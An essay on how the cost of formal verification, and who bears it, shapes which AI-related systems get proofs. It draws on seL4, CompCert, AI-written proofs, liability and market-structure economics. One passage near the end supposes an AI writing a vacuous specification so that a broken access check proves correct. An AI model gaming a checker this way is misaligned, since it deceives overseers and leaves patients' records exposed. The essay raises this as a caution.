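# How the cost of formal verification shapes which AI systems get verified

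## What gets verified and what it costs

Formal verification means proving that a system meets a precisely stated specification, using a proof that a computer checks. Engineers have applied it to operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic code, and more recently to software that AI systems depend on. For most of its history, proofs have been expensive to make but cheap to reuse, because a proof about a program holds for every identical copy, provided the proof's assumptions hold where the copy runs. Whether anyone pays for a proof therefore depends heavily on the number of copies.

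Suppose one AI assistant can read the mail and files of its four million users, and another AI system reads patient charts and suggests drug doses in forty hospitals. Both need a proof that the code controlling access to records never lets the wrong person read one. If the proof costs $4 million for either system, it costs $1 per user of the assistant and $100,000 per hospital, even though a leaked chart harms a patient just as much when few hospitals use the software. Whether real costs favor widely used systems in this way depends on what the proof covers and how the cost is counted.

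### How a verification runs

Both systems might contain a function like the one below. A "grant" is an entry that gives one user access to one record until the grant expires.

```
def may_read(user, record, grants, now):
    if user.suspended:
        return False
    if record.owner == user.id:
        return True
    for g in grants:
        if g.user == user.id and g.record == record.id:
            if now < g.expires:
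                return True
    return False
```

The work starts with the specification, the exact statement of what the function must do. Here it could be that, for every user, record, list of grants and time, the function returns True exactly when the user is not suspended and either owns the record or holds an unexpired grant for it. With "only when" in place of "exactly when", a function that always returned False would meet the specification, and a hospital could have a correct proof for a function that blocked everyone from its charts.

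The next step is to build a mathematical model of the program and its surroundings. People write proofs in a proof assistant, a program such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, which works only on mathematical objects. The model has to specify what `==` means for two identifiers, where `now` comes from, and whether another process can edit the list of grants while the loop is running. Building it can be a large job. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the C code of a small operating-system kernel, also called seL4, matches its specification. To do so, they modelled C down to the padding inside data structures and arithmetic on memory addresses. They also assumed that programs running on the kernel could take any action available to them, so the proof covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones.

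The proof takes each case in turn. If the user is suspended, the function correctly returns False, and if the user owns the record, it correctly returns True. The loop is harder and needs an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. Here the invariant is that none of the grants examined so far gives this user access to this record now. This is trivially true before the first pass. On each pass, either the next grant matches and the function correctly returns True, or it doesn't match and the invariant now covers one more grant. If the loop runs out, the invariant covers the whole list, so False is the right answer.

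Verification is easy for ten lines of code. In a kernel, where dozens of data structures refer to each other, most of the work goes into invariants. Around 80% of the properties that Klein and colleagues proved were about preserving them.

A failed proof attempt can also be useful. If the programmer had typed `<=` instead of `<`, the proof could not be completed, but someone could prove the negation of the claim. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* notes that such a proof amounts to a concrete counterexample. Here, that would be a user whose grant expires at exactly the current time.

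The proof assistant then checks every step mechanically. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020), a survey of proof engineering, covers only tools whose proofs a small checking program can verify independently. With such a checker, nobody needs to trust whoever wrote the proof. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) rests much of its case for AI-written proofs on this point. If a language model produces nonsense, the checker will reject it and force another try.

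The proof still depends on assumptions. For `may_read`, these would include that the login system has identified the user correctly, the clock is right, the compiler or interpreter behaves as modelled, and the rest of the application actually calls the function before it displays a record. Klein and colleagues assumed the correctness of the compiler, the assembly code, the boot code, cache management and the hardware. They also concede that code proved to match a specification can reproduce any mistake in it, though their specification is a third the size of the C code and simpler to reason about. The mistake can be as simple as a missing rule. If a hospital lets any doctor on duty open any chart in an emergency, the specification above has no clause for it, and a perfectly verified function would deny the doctor access.

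Bugs do turn up in the assumptions behind proofs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib, which means running it on huge numbers of machine-generated inputs. In 105 million runs, the library's own code produced no memory errors. The fuzzing found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered, including a buffer overflow in the runtime that Lean programs depend on.

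### Proof, testing and certification

A tester runs the program on chosen inputs and looks at the results. Keles (2026) writes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that a proof supports a "forall" claim, while a test supports an "exists" claim. A tester who never tries a grant at the exact moment of expiry will miss the `<=` error. Testers can't try every input, because 64-bit identifiers alone allow about 18 billion billion different users.

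There is decent evidence that this matters in practice. Before the seL4 team began proving the C code in earnest, student projects and a port to another type of processor had uncovered 16 defects in it. Verification uncovered another 144, many of them simple typos. This comparison probably overstates the advantage of proof somewhat, because the 16 came from ordinary use rather than a determined testing campaign. CompCert, an optimising C compiler with a machine-checked proof that it translates programs correctly, allows a fairer comparison. Ringer and colleagues report that the testing tool Csmith found 79 bugs in the GCC compiler, 202 in LLVM, and none in the verified parts of CompCert.

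Testing, however, runs the real program on the real machine, including the runtime, which is how it found problems in the zlib experiment that the proofs had left out. Keles adds that any engineer can confirm a bug report, while a claim of verification rests on definitions and models that few people can review.

In certification, an authority approves a system based on documents, tests and reviews, which may or may not include proofs. The best-known case is avionics. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts an industry standard called DO-178C as one means of compliance, "but not the only means". The standard sets objectives for the development process and describes the activities that satisfy them and the evidence to keep. A safety assessment assigns each piece of software a level based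 on how bad its failure would be, and the developer must meet every objective for that level. Most of the evidence comes from documenting the process and testing the software.

DO-333, a supplement to the main standard, covers formal methods. Developers apply it only if they use those methods, and always alongside the main standard. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), a set of slides from shortly before publication, presents formal methods as something developers can use as much or as little as they like. Formal analysis could replace some of the tests, but some testing would always be necessary. Adoption evidently needed help, since NASA's *DO 333 case studies* came out of a 2012 task given to Boeing and Rockwell Collins to make it easier to use formal methods in certification. An airliner can therefore fly on certified software that nobody has proved anything about,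 while a developer may have a machine-checked proof without any authority's approval.

### What "verifying an AI system" can mean

People who talk about verifying an AI system may have any of three objects in mind.

One possible target of verification is the trained network, meaning the numbers that training produces. A proof about it would cover its outputs for every input in some range, for example that a diagnosis stays the same under any tiny change to the scan. The specification is often the first obstacle, because nobody knows how to write "suggests the right dose" as a formula.

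Another target of verification is the ordinary software around the network, including permission checks like `may_read`, sandboxes that confine code the model has written, and guards that block any dose above a ceiling. Engineers can assume that the network might request anything, as the seL4 team did with user programs. A guard proved correct under that assumption will block doses above the ceiling however badly the network behaves, but it won't stop a wrong dose below the ceiling.

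The last is the software that runs the model, which takes in text from many customers at once and computes the next token (a word or piece of a word) for each. Donaldson (2026) describes Keystone, a new project at Imperial College London and EPFL to build such software with machine-checked guarantees. This software is an attractive target because it has a clean specification, in which the next token is a well-defined mathematical function of the network's weights and the preceding tokens. The project must show that a fast implementation, with caching and batching, computes that function. Donaldson also worries that isolation could fail between customers whose queries share a graphics processor. A finished proof of the computation would establish that the model runs as trained, even if the trained model gives bad advice.

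People can share some of these objects more widely than others. Thousands of products can run on one piece of serving software, while the network in the dosing tool may exist only in those forty hospitals.

Even when it is clear what was verified, the word "verified" is too vague. Keles wants people to stop speaking of "formally verified software" and to name the properties they have proved and the thing they have proved them about. Two recent announcements show why. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports as its headline result that the AI model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the scope. The proofs cover 239 test entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a modelled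 processor and operating system. The property proved is that the program exits normally without crashing, which a library could satisfy while still computing wrong answers.

Similarly, Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (2026) announced proofs of the messaging app Signal's core cryptographic protections, down to machine instructions. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proofs covered a test program for one-to-one sessions and messaging, not Signal's whole library. Both results are substantial, but neither proves that the software works.

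### How people count the cost

The traditional unit of verification effort is the person-year. The seL4 proof took about 20, of which about 9 went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Klein and colleagues expected the proof for a similar new kernel to take about 6 if the team inherited the tools and methods from seL4. Person-years don't measure how scarce and expensive the people are, or most of the work once a machine writes the proofs.

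Dollars per line of code makes budgets easier to compare. Klein and colleagues cite an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line for certification at a high level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security. At that rate, certifying seL4's 8,700 lines would have cost $87 million. Klein and colleagues also argue that this certification provides far less assurance than their proof, though they have an interest in the comparison. Dollars per line does not reflect that difference in assurance. It also treats all lines alike, although a line that touches a shared data structure can cost far more to verify than one that adds two numbers.

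Researchers often measure verification effort by the proof-to-code ratio, the number of lines of proof per line of program. Published ratios for the CompCert compiler alone range from just over five to eight. Donaldson counts 32,000 lines of proof and 6,000 of compiler, a little over five to one, but leaves out another 4,000 lines that define the programming languages involved. Ringer and colleagues put the compiler proper at 13% of the development and specifications and proofs at 87%, or nearly seven to one. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), from the project behind Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, gives eight to one.

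With AI-written proofs, the ratio has lost most of its value as a guide to cost, because a model can write thousands of lines in the afternoon an expert may spend on one. Kohli and Chaudhuri report over three million lines for the Signal work, while EconoTimes reports about 6.5 million. Keles credits Claude with a billion lines of Rocq on the Anthropic project.

AI companies charge by the token, so the computing cost of a machine-written proof is the number of tokens used multiplied by the current price. This leaves out the work of the people who write the specification, build the model and review both. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude produced 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, but the theorem's statement was already centuries old. Software rarely comes with a ready-made statement of what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue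 that the bottleneck has already moved to specification and modelling. They write for a company that sells verification services, but Donaldson, an academic, similarly warns that no proof checker can catch a mistake in the specification.

All of these units measure how much a proof costs. For the assistant and the dosing tool it matters just as much how often somebody has to pay. Call the fixed cost *F*: what it takes to verify the system once, however many copies people then use. Call the per-deployment cost *D*: what each site must spend again, for instance on checking that its login system and clock behave as the proof assumes. And call the cost of re-verification *R*: repairing the proof after the program, the platform or the specification changes. It can be large, as when one change to under 5% of seL4's code took about a person-year to re-verify. With *n* sites sharing one version and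 *k* changes over its life, each site's share is

$$\frac{F + kR}{n} + D$$

If *F* stays at $4 million and, purely for illustration, there are five changes at $200,000 each and $20,000 of checking per site, each of the forty hospitals owes $145,000. The assistant's maker runs a single installation, so it pays *D* once and spends about $1.25 per user. If AI provers cut *F* and *R* to a tenth, each hospital's share drops to $32,500. Of that, $20,000 is for checking at its own site, which cheaper proofs do not reduce. If the hospitals each insist on their own modified version, they also share much less of the cost in the first term.

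Some advice on where to spend verification money already favours a large *n*. The lower-risk bets that *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends include codebases of under 200,000 lines that are already in wide use.

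## The view that only widely used systems repay a proof

Even advocates of formal verification accept that it has not been worth its cost for most software. Kleppmann, who expects AI to change this, says that for most systems the expected cost of bugs has been lower than the cost of the proofs that would eliminate them. Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues (2025), who are building an operating system on the seL4 kernel, put the cost of the kernel's proof at about $350 per line of code in *Fast, Secure, Adaptable*. They argue that this may be justified for stable infrastructure that many other systems depend on, but is too much for most systems.

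The expense of a proof is only part of the case. A tester with a small budget can run fewer tests and still find bugs, but half a proof guarantees nothing, even if the attempt turns up some bugs. Expertise is also scarce, and Kleppmann guesses that a few hundred people in the world know how to write proofs like seL4's. If one of them spends a year on the dosing tool for forty hospitals, they can't spend that year on the assistant with four million users. So even a funder with no interest in profit should rank systems by the total loss a proof would prevent, and other things being equal, that total grows with the number of users.

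### The break-even count

How many users are enough? With *F* again standing for the fixed cost, let *d* be the amount by which the proof lowers the yearly probability of a failure at one deployment, and *L* the loss from one failure. The per-deployment cost, *D* in the previous formula, becomes a yearly figure, *m*. The proof then saves *d·L − m* per deployment in a year, and it pays for itself within the year once the number of deployments reaches

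$$N^* = \frac{F}{d \cdot L - m}$$

Suppose *F* is $3 million, roughly the total for seL4 at $350 a line, and the proof removes a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a failure that would cost $50,000, so *d·L* is $50. If *m* is $10, each deployment saves $40 a year and the break-even count is 75,000 deployments.

With forty hospitals, the proof would have to avert $75,000 of expected loss at each one in the year, plus that hospital's own *m*. If a serious failure costs a hospital $1.5 million, the proof would have to lower the yearly chance of one by five percentage points. A hospital whose dosing software is that dangerous should probably stop using it, with or without a proof. For the assistant, the proof would have to avert only 75 cents of expected loss per user, plus *m*.

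The formula doesn't require wide use, because a large loss per site can make up for a small number of sites. Suppose a control system runs at forty power stations, a failure at any station would cost $10 billion, and a proof lowers the yearly chance of one by 1 in 10,000 at each. The proof then averts $1 million of expected loss per station each year, so about three stations cover its cost. The view is therefore strongest for systems where a failure does moderate damage at each site. It would be more accurate to say that only systems with large total losses repay a proof, but for most commercial software, those losses do come from large numbers of users.

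If *F* falls a hundredfold, to $30,000, the break-even count falls to 750, and each of the forty hospitals needs to avert only $750 plus *m*. But *m* may not fall with *F*. If *m* exceeds *d·L*, every additional deployment adds to the loss, and no number of deployments is enough to break even, even if the proof is free. With the $20,000 of checking per site supposed earlier, a hospital that expects to avert $15,000 a year should decline a free proof.

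Counting the benefits of proofs over a single year understates their value. In the first example, ignoring interest, a program that runs unchanged for ten years needs only 7,500 deployments for its proof to break even. But few programs stay unchanged for that long, and each repair to the proof adds to *F*.

*d* is the hardest quantity to estimate, because serious failures are rare and there are few verified systems to compare with unverified ones. It should also measure the improvement over whatever else the money could buy. If cheap testing would remove nine-tenths of the failures in the example, the proof's contribution falls from $50 to $5 per deployment, which is less than *m*.

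### Whose losses count

The calculation so far includes everyone's losses, but a developer deciding whether to pay for a proof will mostly consider its own. Kleppmann points out that users, rather than developers, bear the losses from bugs. If the dosing tool leaks a chart, the patient suffers first and the hospital may face a lawsuit, while the developer may lose almost nothing.

Let *s* be the share of the loss that reaches the developer through damages, refunds or lost sales. If the developer pays both *F* and *m*, its break-even count is

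$$N^*_{dev} = \frac{F}{s \cdot d \cdot L - m}$$

A modest difference in *s* can have a large effect, because *m* comes off a smaller saving:

| Who decides | Fixed cost *F* | Averted loss that counts, per deployment | *m* | Break-even count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $3 million | $50 | $10 | 75,000 |
| Developer bearing half the loss | $3 million | $25 | $10 | 200,000 |
| Society, with a cheaper proof | $30,000 | $50 | $10 | 750 |
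| Developer bearing half, with a cheaper proof | $30,000 | $25 | $10 | 2,000 |
| Developer bearing a fifth | any | $10 | $10 | none is enough |

For a system with 100,000 deployments, the $3 million proof would leave society $1 million better off but a developer who bears half the loss $1.5 million worse off. In these examples, the market fails to produce a socially worthwhile proof for systems with between 75,000 and 200,000 deployments. Below 75,000, the proof isn't worth its cost to anyone, so going without one is the right decision, even if the people affected don't welcome it.

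Developers can charge more for a verified product and so capture some of what the proof saves their users. A hospital should be willing to pay up to the amount that the proof saves it. But patients don't buy the software, so the price may not reflect their losses, even if the hospital understands the proof perfectly. Wide use doesn't solve this problem. A company whose four million users would find it hard to switch may lose very few of them after a leak, and then *s* is close to zero no matter how large *N* is.

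Does competition make companies take more of the loss into account? Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer-service chatbot. When the chatbot misbehaves, for example by giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, the firms lose money through penalties or damage to their reputations. The supplier first chooses how much to invest in safety and bargains with each firm over its fee. Each firm then decides how much extra safety training to pay for, and finally how much to sell. The accident cost per unit sold, beyond what no amount of training can remove, is

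$$\frac{b}{(k + n^{\rho})^{\beta}}$$

where *k* is the amount of safety data the firm collects and *n* the amount the supplier collects. The exponent *ρ*, between 0 and 1, discounts the supplier's data because they fit the firm's task less well. The size of the accident cost depends on *b*, and *β* determines how quickly more data reduce it.

In this model each firm tops up the supplier's data to a target level, which rises with the size of the market. If *β* is 1, a market with four times as many customers has a target twice as high. This supports the idea that wide use attracts safety spending, but safety data can be bought in any quantity, so a firm in a small market can buy a little less. The forty hospitals can't do that with a proof without giving up some of what it guarantees.

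Tsoy also finds that competing firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, since a firm that lowers its costs takes sales from its rivals. In markets with many firms and similar products, they even invest more than would maximise "market welfare", the industry's profit plus consumers' gains from buying. If the products are halfway to perfect substitutes, this happens with eight or more firms. Market welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, so the result is a poor guide to whether firms spend enough to prevent that harm.

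Tsoy concludes that competition among these firms generally leads to more safety investment than coordination would, but stronger competition doesn't always help. Additional rivals reduce each firm's profits and the amount it wants to invest. The supplier may also invest too little, because bargaining leaves it with only part of the value its safety work creates for the firms. Its incentive to invest grows with the number of firms it serves, and if it serves enough of them, it may invest so much that they invest nothing themselves.

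One extension of the model is directly relevant to *s*. Moving existing liability from the firms to the supplier changes the fees but not the amount of safety investment, because the supplier passes the cost on. Investment depends on how much of the loss the supplier and the firms bear in total. Creating new liability does raise investment, provided that safety work can reduce the accidents. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that accidents already cost the firms something. If *b* is zero, the firms invest nothing in safety, however strong the competition.

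### Why small groups of buyers go without

Even buyers who understand proofs and are willing to pay for one may not get it. The economist Michael Spence gave the standard explanation in *Product Selection, Fixed Costs, and Monopolistic Competition* (1976). A seller that must cover a setup cost decides what to produce based on revenue, which is usually less than what the product is worth to its buyers.

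Suppose ten of the forty hospitals would each pay $200,000 for a verified dosing tool and the other thirty would each pay $50,000. The proof is worth $3.5 million to them in total, more than its $3 million cost. But the developer earns only $2 million whether it charges $200,000 and sells to ten hospitals or charges $50,000 and sells to all forty. No single price covers the cost, so nobody makes the proof.

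This example only works if the developer has to charge everyone the same price. Forty hospitals are few enough that the developer could negotiate with each one, or that they could pool their money and commission the proof themselves. Individual negotiation is plausible, since business customers often pay negotiated prices. Spence's problem is worse for small groups of scattered individuals, such as people with a rare disability who rely on the same speech software.

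Spence also described how a market can end up with too many products. A new product takes some of its customers from existing ones, so its sales can exceed what it adds to total welfare. Dixit and Stiglitz, in *Monopolistic Competition and Optimum Product Diversity* (1977), likewise argue that with fixed costs and free entry, it is not obvious in which direction the market errs. Lancaster, in *The Economics of Product Variety*, adds that even slight economies of scale will generally prevent a market from supplying all the variety that people might want, because each extra variant has to be worth the higher unit costs. Some gaps in verification are therefore efficient. The theory predicts that small groups will often go without verified systems, but showing that this is a mistake requires a calculation like the one for the hospitals.

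Joel Waldfogel argued in *The Tyranny of the Market* (2007) that when fixed costs are large, how well a market serves someone depends on how many others want the same thing, which can leave people with minority tastes poorly served. In his research on American radio, black listeners were better served in cities with more black residents, while additional white residents did little for them. For a proof, the group that matters is the people who want the same specification. If thirty of the forty hospitals let doctors override the access rules in an emergency and ten do not, the hospitals may form two smaller groups instead of one.

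### Why only a few verified designs might survive

A separate body of theory concerns how many competing designs a market can support. A larger market or a lower fixed cost normally makes room for more sellers, but Shaked and Sutton (1983), in *Natural Oligopolies*, proved that in some markets this stops being true.

In their model, products differ in quality, and at equal prices every buyer would choose the better one. Each buyer buys at most one product, and richer buyers will pay more for quality. Suppose improving quality takes mostly research or other fixed spending, so a copy of a good product costs hardly more to supply than a copy of a bad one. If every product sold for what a copy costs to supply, everyone would choose the best. Competition among the better products then drives their prices so low that nobody wants the worse ones at any price that covers the cost of a copy.

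The limit can be very low. If copies cost nothing to supply, the model's equations imply that the best product attracts at least every buyer who earns more than half the highest income, and that the top two products together attract everyone who earns more than a quarter of it. A third seller then has no customers if the richest buyer earns less than four times as much as the poorest.

Once a market has reached its limit on sellers, neither growth nor a further fall in fixed costs makes room for another. A hundredfold fall in *F* reduces the break-even count a hundredfold, but it may not change how many rival products of different quality can coexist, so cheap proofs may not produce a great variety of verified designs.

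John Sutton developed the idea in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), where firms choose how much to spend on fixed costs such as research and advertising. As the market grows, the leading firms can spend more on attracting buyers, which raises the cost of competing with them and keeps the market concentrated. Sutton's evidence came from food and drink industries, which are very different from operating-system kernels. Ferguson (2015), in *Endogenous Product Differentiation, Market Size and Prices*, continues this line of research but has firms use their fixed spending to make products more distinctive. A developer that paid for a proof tailored to children's wards would be closer to Ferguson's case and might keep a small market to itself.

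A proof fits Shaked and Sutton's theory in that it is expensive to make and free to copy, but the theory also requires all buyers to rank the products in the same order when each is available at the cost of supplying it. Buyers may roughly agree on how to rank two kernels that do the same job, but they won't agree on a verified mail assistant and an unverified dosing tool, because a hospital that needs to calculate doses has no use for the assistant, however good its access control. Any pressure towards fewer designs should therefore operate within a category of software, and more strongly for kernels than for hospital tools.

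Shaked and Sutton's limit on the number of sellers also requires that the cost of supplying each copy, which includes *m*, rise only slowly with quality. If a verified product costs $10 more to deploy at each site and both products sell at cost, a buyer who expects verification to avert $5 of loss will prefer the unverified product, while one who expects it to avert $50 will prefer the verified one. The buyers then rank the products differently, and the limit can disappear. Lahmandi-Ayed (2000), in another article called *Natural Oligopolies*, found the existing conditions incomplete even for sellers with constant unit costs, and extended them to sellers whose unit costs change with output.

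Shaked and Sutton's limit also fails when some buyers are indifferent between qualities. In their example, copies cost nothing and some buyers have almost no income, so sellers of lower and lower quality can keep entering, each finding a few customers at a price above zero. Buyers who attach no value to a proof could similarly keep unverified products in business. If no buyer can recognise a proof, it earns no extra revenue, and the developer's only reasons to pay for it are to limit liability and to avoid failures that would harm the developer itself.

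Proofs are easier for buyers to check than most claims about quality, because a buyer with access to the files can rerun the checker. But most buyers can't judge what the theorem covers, so they would need a regulator, an insurer or a trusted reviewer to turn the proof into something they can compare across systems.

Even where the conditions hold, the theory doesn't predict that everyone will use the same design. Shaked and Sutton allow for any number of sellers offering an identical basic product at cost, alongside the few that offer something better. In software, this could mean a few verified kernels and many free unverified ones.

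### When people check each result

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, also argue that verification is becoming the scarce resource as AI makes other work cheap. They use "verification" much more broadly than formal proof, mostly to mean people checking what an AI system has done. They count checks that have become mechanical, such as running a unit test, as ordinary execution. By that definition, running a proof checker is also execution, and verification is deciding whether the theorem was the right one to prove.

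In their model, the cost of checking a task is

$$c_H = \frac{w \cdot t}{S}$$

where *w* is the expert's wage, *t* is the time it takes for the truth about the outcome to emerge, and *S* is the expert's experience. A compiler error shows up in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years to reveal itself. The company using the AI has a budget *B* for checking each task. If the AI does the task more cheaply than a person but checking costs more than *B*, the company has an incentive to use the AI without the check. Catalini and colleagues expect this zone to grow, because computing power expands faster than human expertise.

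The cost in this model recurs with every task, so it behaves more like *m* than *F*. This suggests that a proof could be worth its cost even for a system with few deployments, if each one handles many tasks. Suppose a pharmacist's check costs $5 and each of the forty hospitals receives a hundred dose suggestions a day. The checks cost $20,000 a day, so a $3 million proof that made them unnecessary would pay for itself in 150 days. Making them unnecessary is difficult, however, because even with a proved dose ceiling the pharmacist would still have to look for wrong doses below it.

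Catalini and colleagues also give liability more weight than the number of users. They expect companies to hire expert checkers where failure is expensive for the company itself, as in healthcare, finance and defence, but not where harm is spread thinly or the law is weak. On this account, the dosing tool might get more scrutiny than the mail assistant, even though it has only a tiny fraction as many users.

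They also predict that the best experts will gather in a few firms with enough capital to insure the results, so that "high-assurance verification becomes a good provided by a specialized oligopoly". They only sketch this part of the theory and leave the full model for a later version. The prediction concerns the number of firms that vouch for systems, which could be small even if those firms vouched for thousands of designs.

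### Three claims that can come apart

Even if wide use attracts proofs, specialised systems will not necessarily go without them. If AI makes proofs cheap enough, popular systems could get them first and specialised ones soon afterwards. And if specialised systems do go without proofs, their users will not necessarily move to a smaller number of verified designs. Hospitals could go without a verified dosing tool for decades and keep using the unverified one, because no verified product does the same job.

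The claim that wide use attracts proofs has the most direct support. It follows from the break-even count when losses per user are similar, and *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends favouring codebases already in wide use on this basis. Tsoy's model supports a similar conclusion about safety spending in general. The claim can still be overstated. Kleppmann notes that formal verification has mostly been done in research projects, and researchers may choose a system because it is interesting.

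Kleppmann, and Heiser and colleagues, come closest to claiming that specialised systems go without proofs, but they say only that proofs have cost too much for most systems, and Kleppmann expects that to change. Spence and Waldfogel were not writing about proofs, but they explain why small groups in particular might lose out. Catalini and colleagues emphasise liability, which gives a reason to expect exceptions, especially in medicine.

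The claim that proofs draw users to fewer designs has the weakest support. Shaked and Sutton describe a mechanism that could have this effect, but neither Kleppmann nor Heiser and colleagues argue that it operates for proofs, and the history of the seL4 kernel counts against the claim. Heiser and colleagues report that seL4 is used in autonomous military aircraft and commercial electric cars, but is still not widely deployed more than a decade after its proof was completed. They say this is because it is too hard to use. Developers must even manage memory themselves, and several companies seem to have abandoned seL4-based projects after a few years. An operating system they could build on mattered more to these developers than a proof, so Heiser and colleagues are now trying to provide such a system.

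## Three opposing views: cheap proofs, shared components, hard specifications

The break-even count is the number of deployments that would cover the fixed cost *F*, taking *F* as given. Some computer scientists expect AI to make *F* so small that even forty hospitals can afford a proof. Others want thousands of different systems to share one *F* by building on the same few verified parts. Some people working on AI safety think *F* hardly matters for AI, because nobody can state the property they would most like to prove.

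### Cheap proofs

Proving properties of software used to take PhD-level training, and Kleppmann notes that even engineers who build medical devices and aircraft rarely did it. By December 2025, language models were getting good at writing proofs, though an expert still had to guide them. Kleppmann thought the models might work without guidance within a few years.

Donaldson argues that AI models can be good at finding proofs and loop invariants, despite being notorious for making things up, because these are hard to find but easy to check. A model's wrong guesses therefore waste only some time and computing. Nobody has such a check for medical advice, where a wrong answer can look exactly like a right one.

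Donaldson's support carries some weight because Donaldson had largely given up on formal methods. After about twelve years of trying to make them work on large programs, Donaldson moved to fuzzing, which found real bugs in such programs. Donaldson became hopeful again with the models of late 2025. Despite having no experience with Lean, Donaldson used it with AI help to write a sizeable proof of a theorem about the random generation of structured data. If others can do the same, the shortage of proof experts will matter much less, though they may find it harder because Donaldson already knew a lot about related methods.

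AI could also reduce *R*, the cost of repairing a proof after a change. Donaldson quotes a 1979 paper by DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, who saw no reason to think a modified program would be easier to verify than the original. That argument would be much weaker if models can update proofs as the code changes, and Donaldson sees growing evidence that they can. Hospitals that want their own version of the dosing tool would benefit most, since every version needs its own repairs.

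Kleppmann adds that a proof could replace work that developers otherwise pay people to do. Someone has to review the code that AI writes, and Kleppmann would rather have the AI prove it correct. If a proof makes *H* dollars of review unnecessary, the break-even count becomes

$$N^* = \frac{F - H}{d \cdot L - m}$$

Suppose *F* has fallen to $30,000 and reviewing the dosing tool's code would cost $50,000. The proof then saves money before any hospital installs the tool. The real saving would be smaller, because people would still have to review the specification.

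Small developers may have to wait for these prices. Donaldson warns that the gains go only to people with access to state-of-the-art models, and that proofs on this scale take a lot of computing. A company with four million users can probably afford both, but a small firm that makes dosing software may not be able to. However, anyone can check a finished proof, so the small firm could buy one from a company with better models without having to trust that company.

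Costs may also be hard to predict. Galois, which does formal methods work for clients, looks forward to "abundant, cheap" proofs in *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure*. It also says that nobody yet knows which verification tasks models do well. When a model gets stuck, the cause could be its reasoning, its training or the tools around it. The average price of a proof could therefore fall without making it much easier to predict what the dosing tool's proof will cost.

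Another of the company's articles, *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, warns that plentiful proofs may not fit together. Researchers have written dozens of incompatible mathematical models of the C language. If one team verifies the dosing tool using one model of C and another team verifies a compiler using a different one, the two proofs can't be combined into a proof about the compiled tool until someone shows that the models agree. Galois wants every major language to have a single shared model. This would add another fixed cost, but all users of the language could split it.

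A proof can be easy to produce and still prove the wrong thing. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* argues that people wrongly assume formal code can't be sloppy. An AI that writes both the specification and the proof for `may_read` might define "unexpired" so that no grant qualifies. It could then prove that a function that ignores grants is correct, and the checker would accept the proof. Donaldson also urges special care before letting AI write both the specification and the proof. Kleppmann agrees that the difficulty will move to the specification, but considers writing a specification vastly easier than writing a proof by hand.

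### Shared components

When many systems share a verified component, the break-even count includes the sites of every system that uses it. Suppose a component costs $3 million to verify and ten thousand specialised systems, each with forty sites, build on it. The cost is then $7.50 per site. Supporters of this approach can accept the arithmetic about wide use and still deny that specialised systems must go without proofs, because the component is widely used even if no system built on it is.

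The seL4 kernel shows how a system can inherit a guarantee. On seL4, a program can use a piece of memory or send a message to another program only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable token for that right. Suppose the dosing tool controls an infusion pump and runs as three programs: the AI that suggests doses, a guard that blocks any dose above a ceiling, and a driver that operates the pump. The developer gives the AI a channel to the guard, and gives only the guard a channel to the driver. As long as the assumptions of the kernel's proof hold, the AI can't bypass the guard. The developer still has to verify the guard and the driver, but these are small programs, and nobody has to prove anything about the AI's billions of parameters.

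The guarantee is stronger than when Klein and colleagues published the first proof, which assumed that the compiler was correct. Heiser and colleagues report that later proofs extend to the compiled binary. Other proofs show that the kernel enforces confidentiality, so programs can't read data they have no right to. A pump also needs its driver to run on time, however busy the AI is. A variant of seL4 provides this, but its verification was still in progress when Heiser and colleagues wrote in 2025.

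LionsOS, the operating system they are building on seL4, extends the same idea to everything above the kernel. Each module has a single job and a narrow interface. For example, the program that operates the network card is separate from the one that shares the card among applications. The first handles pointers to packets but has no access to the memory that holds the packets, so it can't read patient data that passes through the card.

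Small modules should also take much less work to verify. Heiser and colleagues cite a finding that effort grows with the square of the specification's size. If so, a system with a 1,000-line specification takes a hundred times as much work as one with 100 lines, while ten separate modules with 100-line specifications take only ten times as much. Splitting up a system reduces the work only if people can verify each module without considering what the others might do to it, which the kernel's isolation is meant to make possible.

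Developers can also replace one module without changing the rest. Most operating systems use one general policy with many settings, meant to cover every situation. In LionsOS, a developer picks or writes a simple policy for the case at hand, such as which application goes first when the network is overloaded. Heiser and colleagues compare the modules to Lego bricks that come in several colours. A hospital with unusual needs could replace one module and, in principle, pay to verify only that one.

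Heiser and colleagues designed LionsOS to be verified but have not verified it so far, although other researchers have verified a fast network driver. LionsOS beat Linux in their networking tests, which counts against the old objection that splitting a system into many isolated programs makes it too slow. But they built it for embedded systems such as cars and medical devices and do not yet aim to support cloud servers, so it could run the infusion pump but not the server that stores the charts.

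#### Amazon's authorization engine

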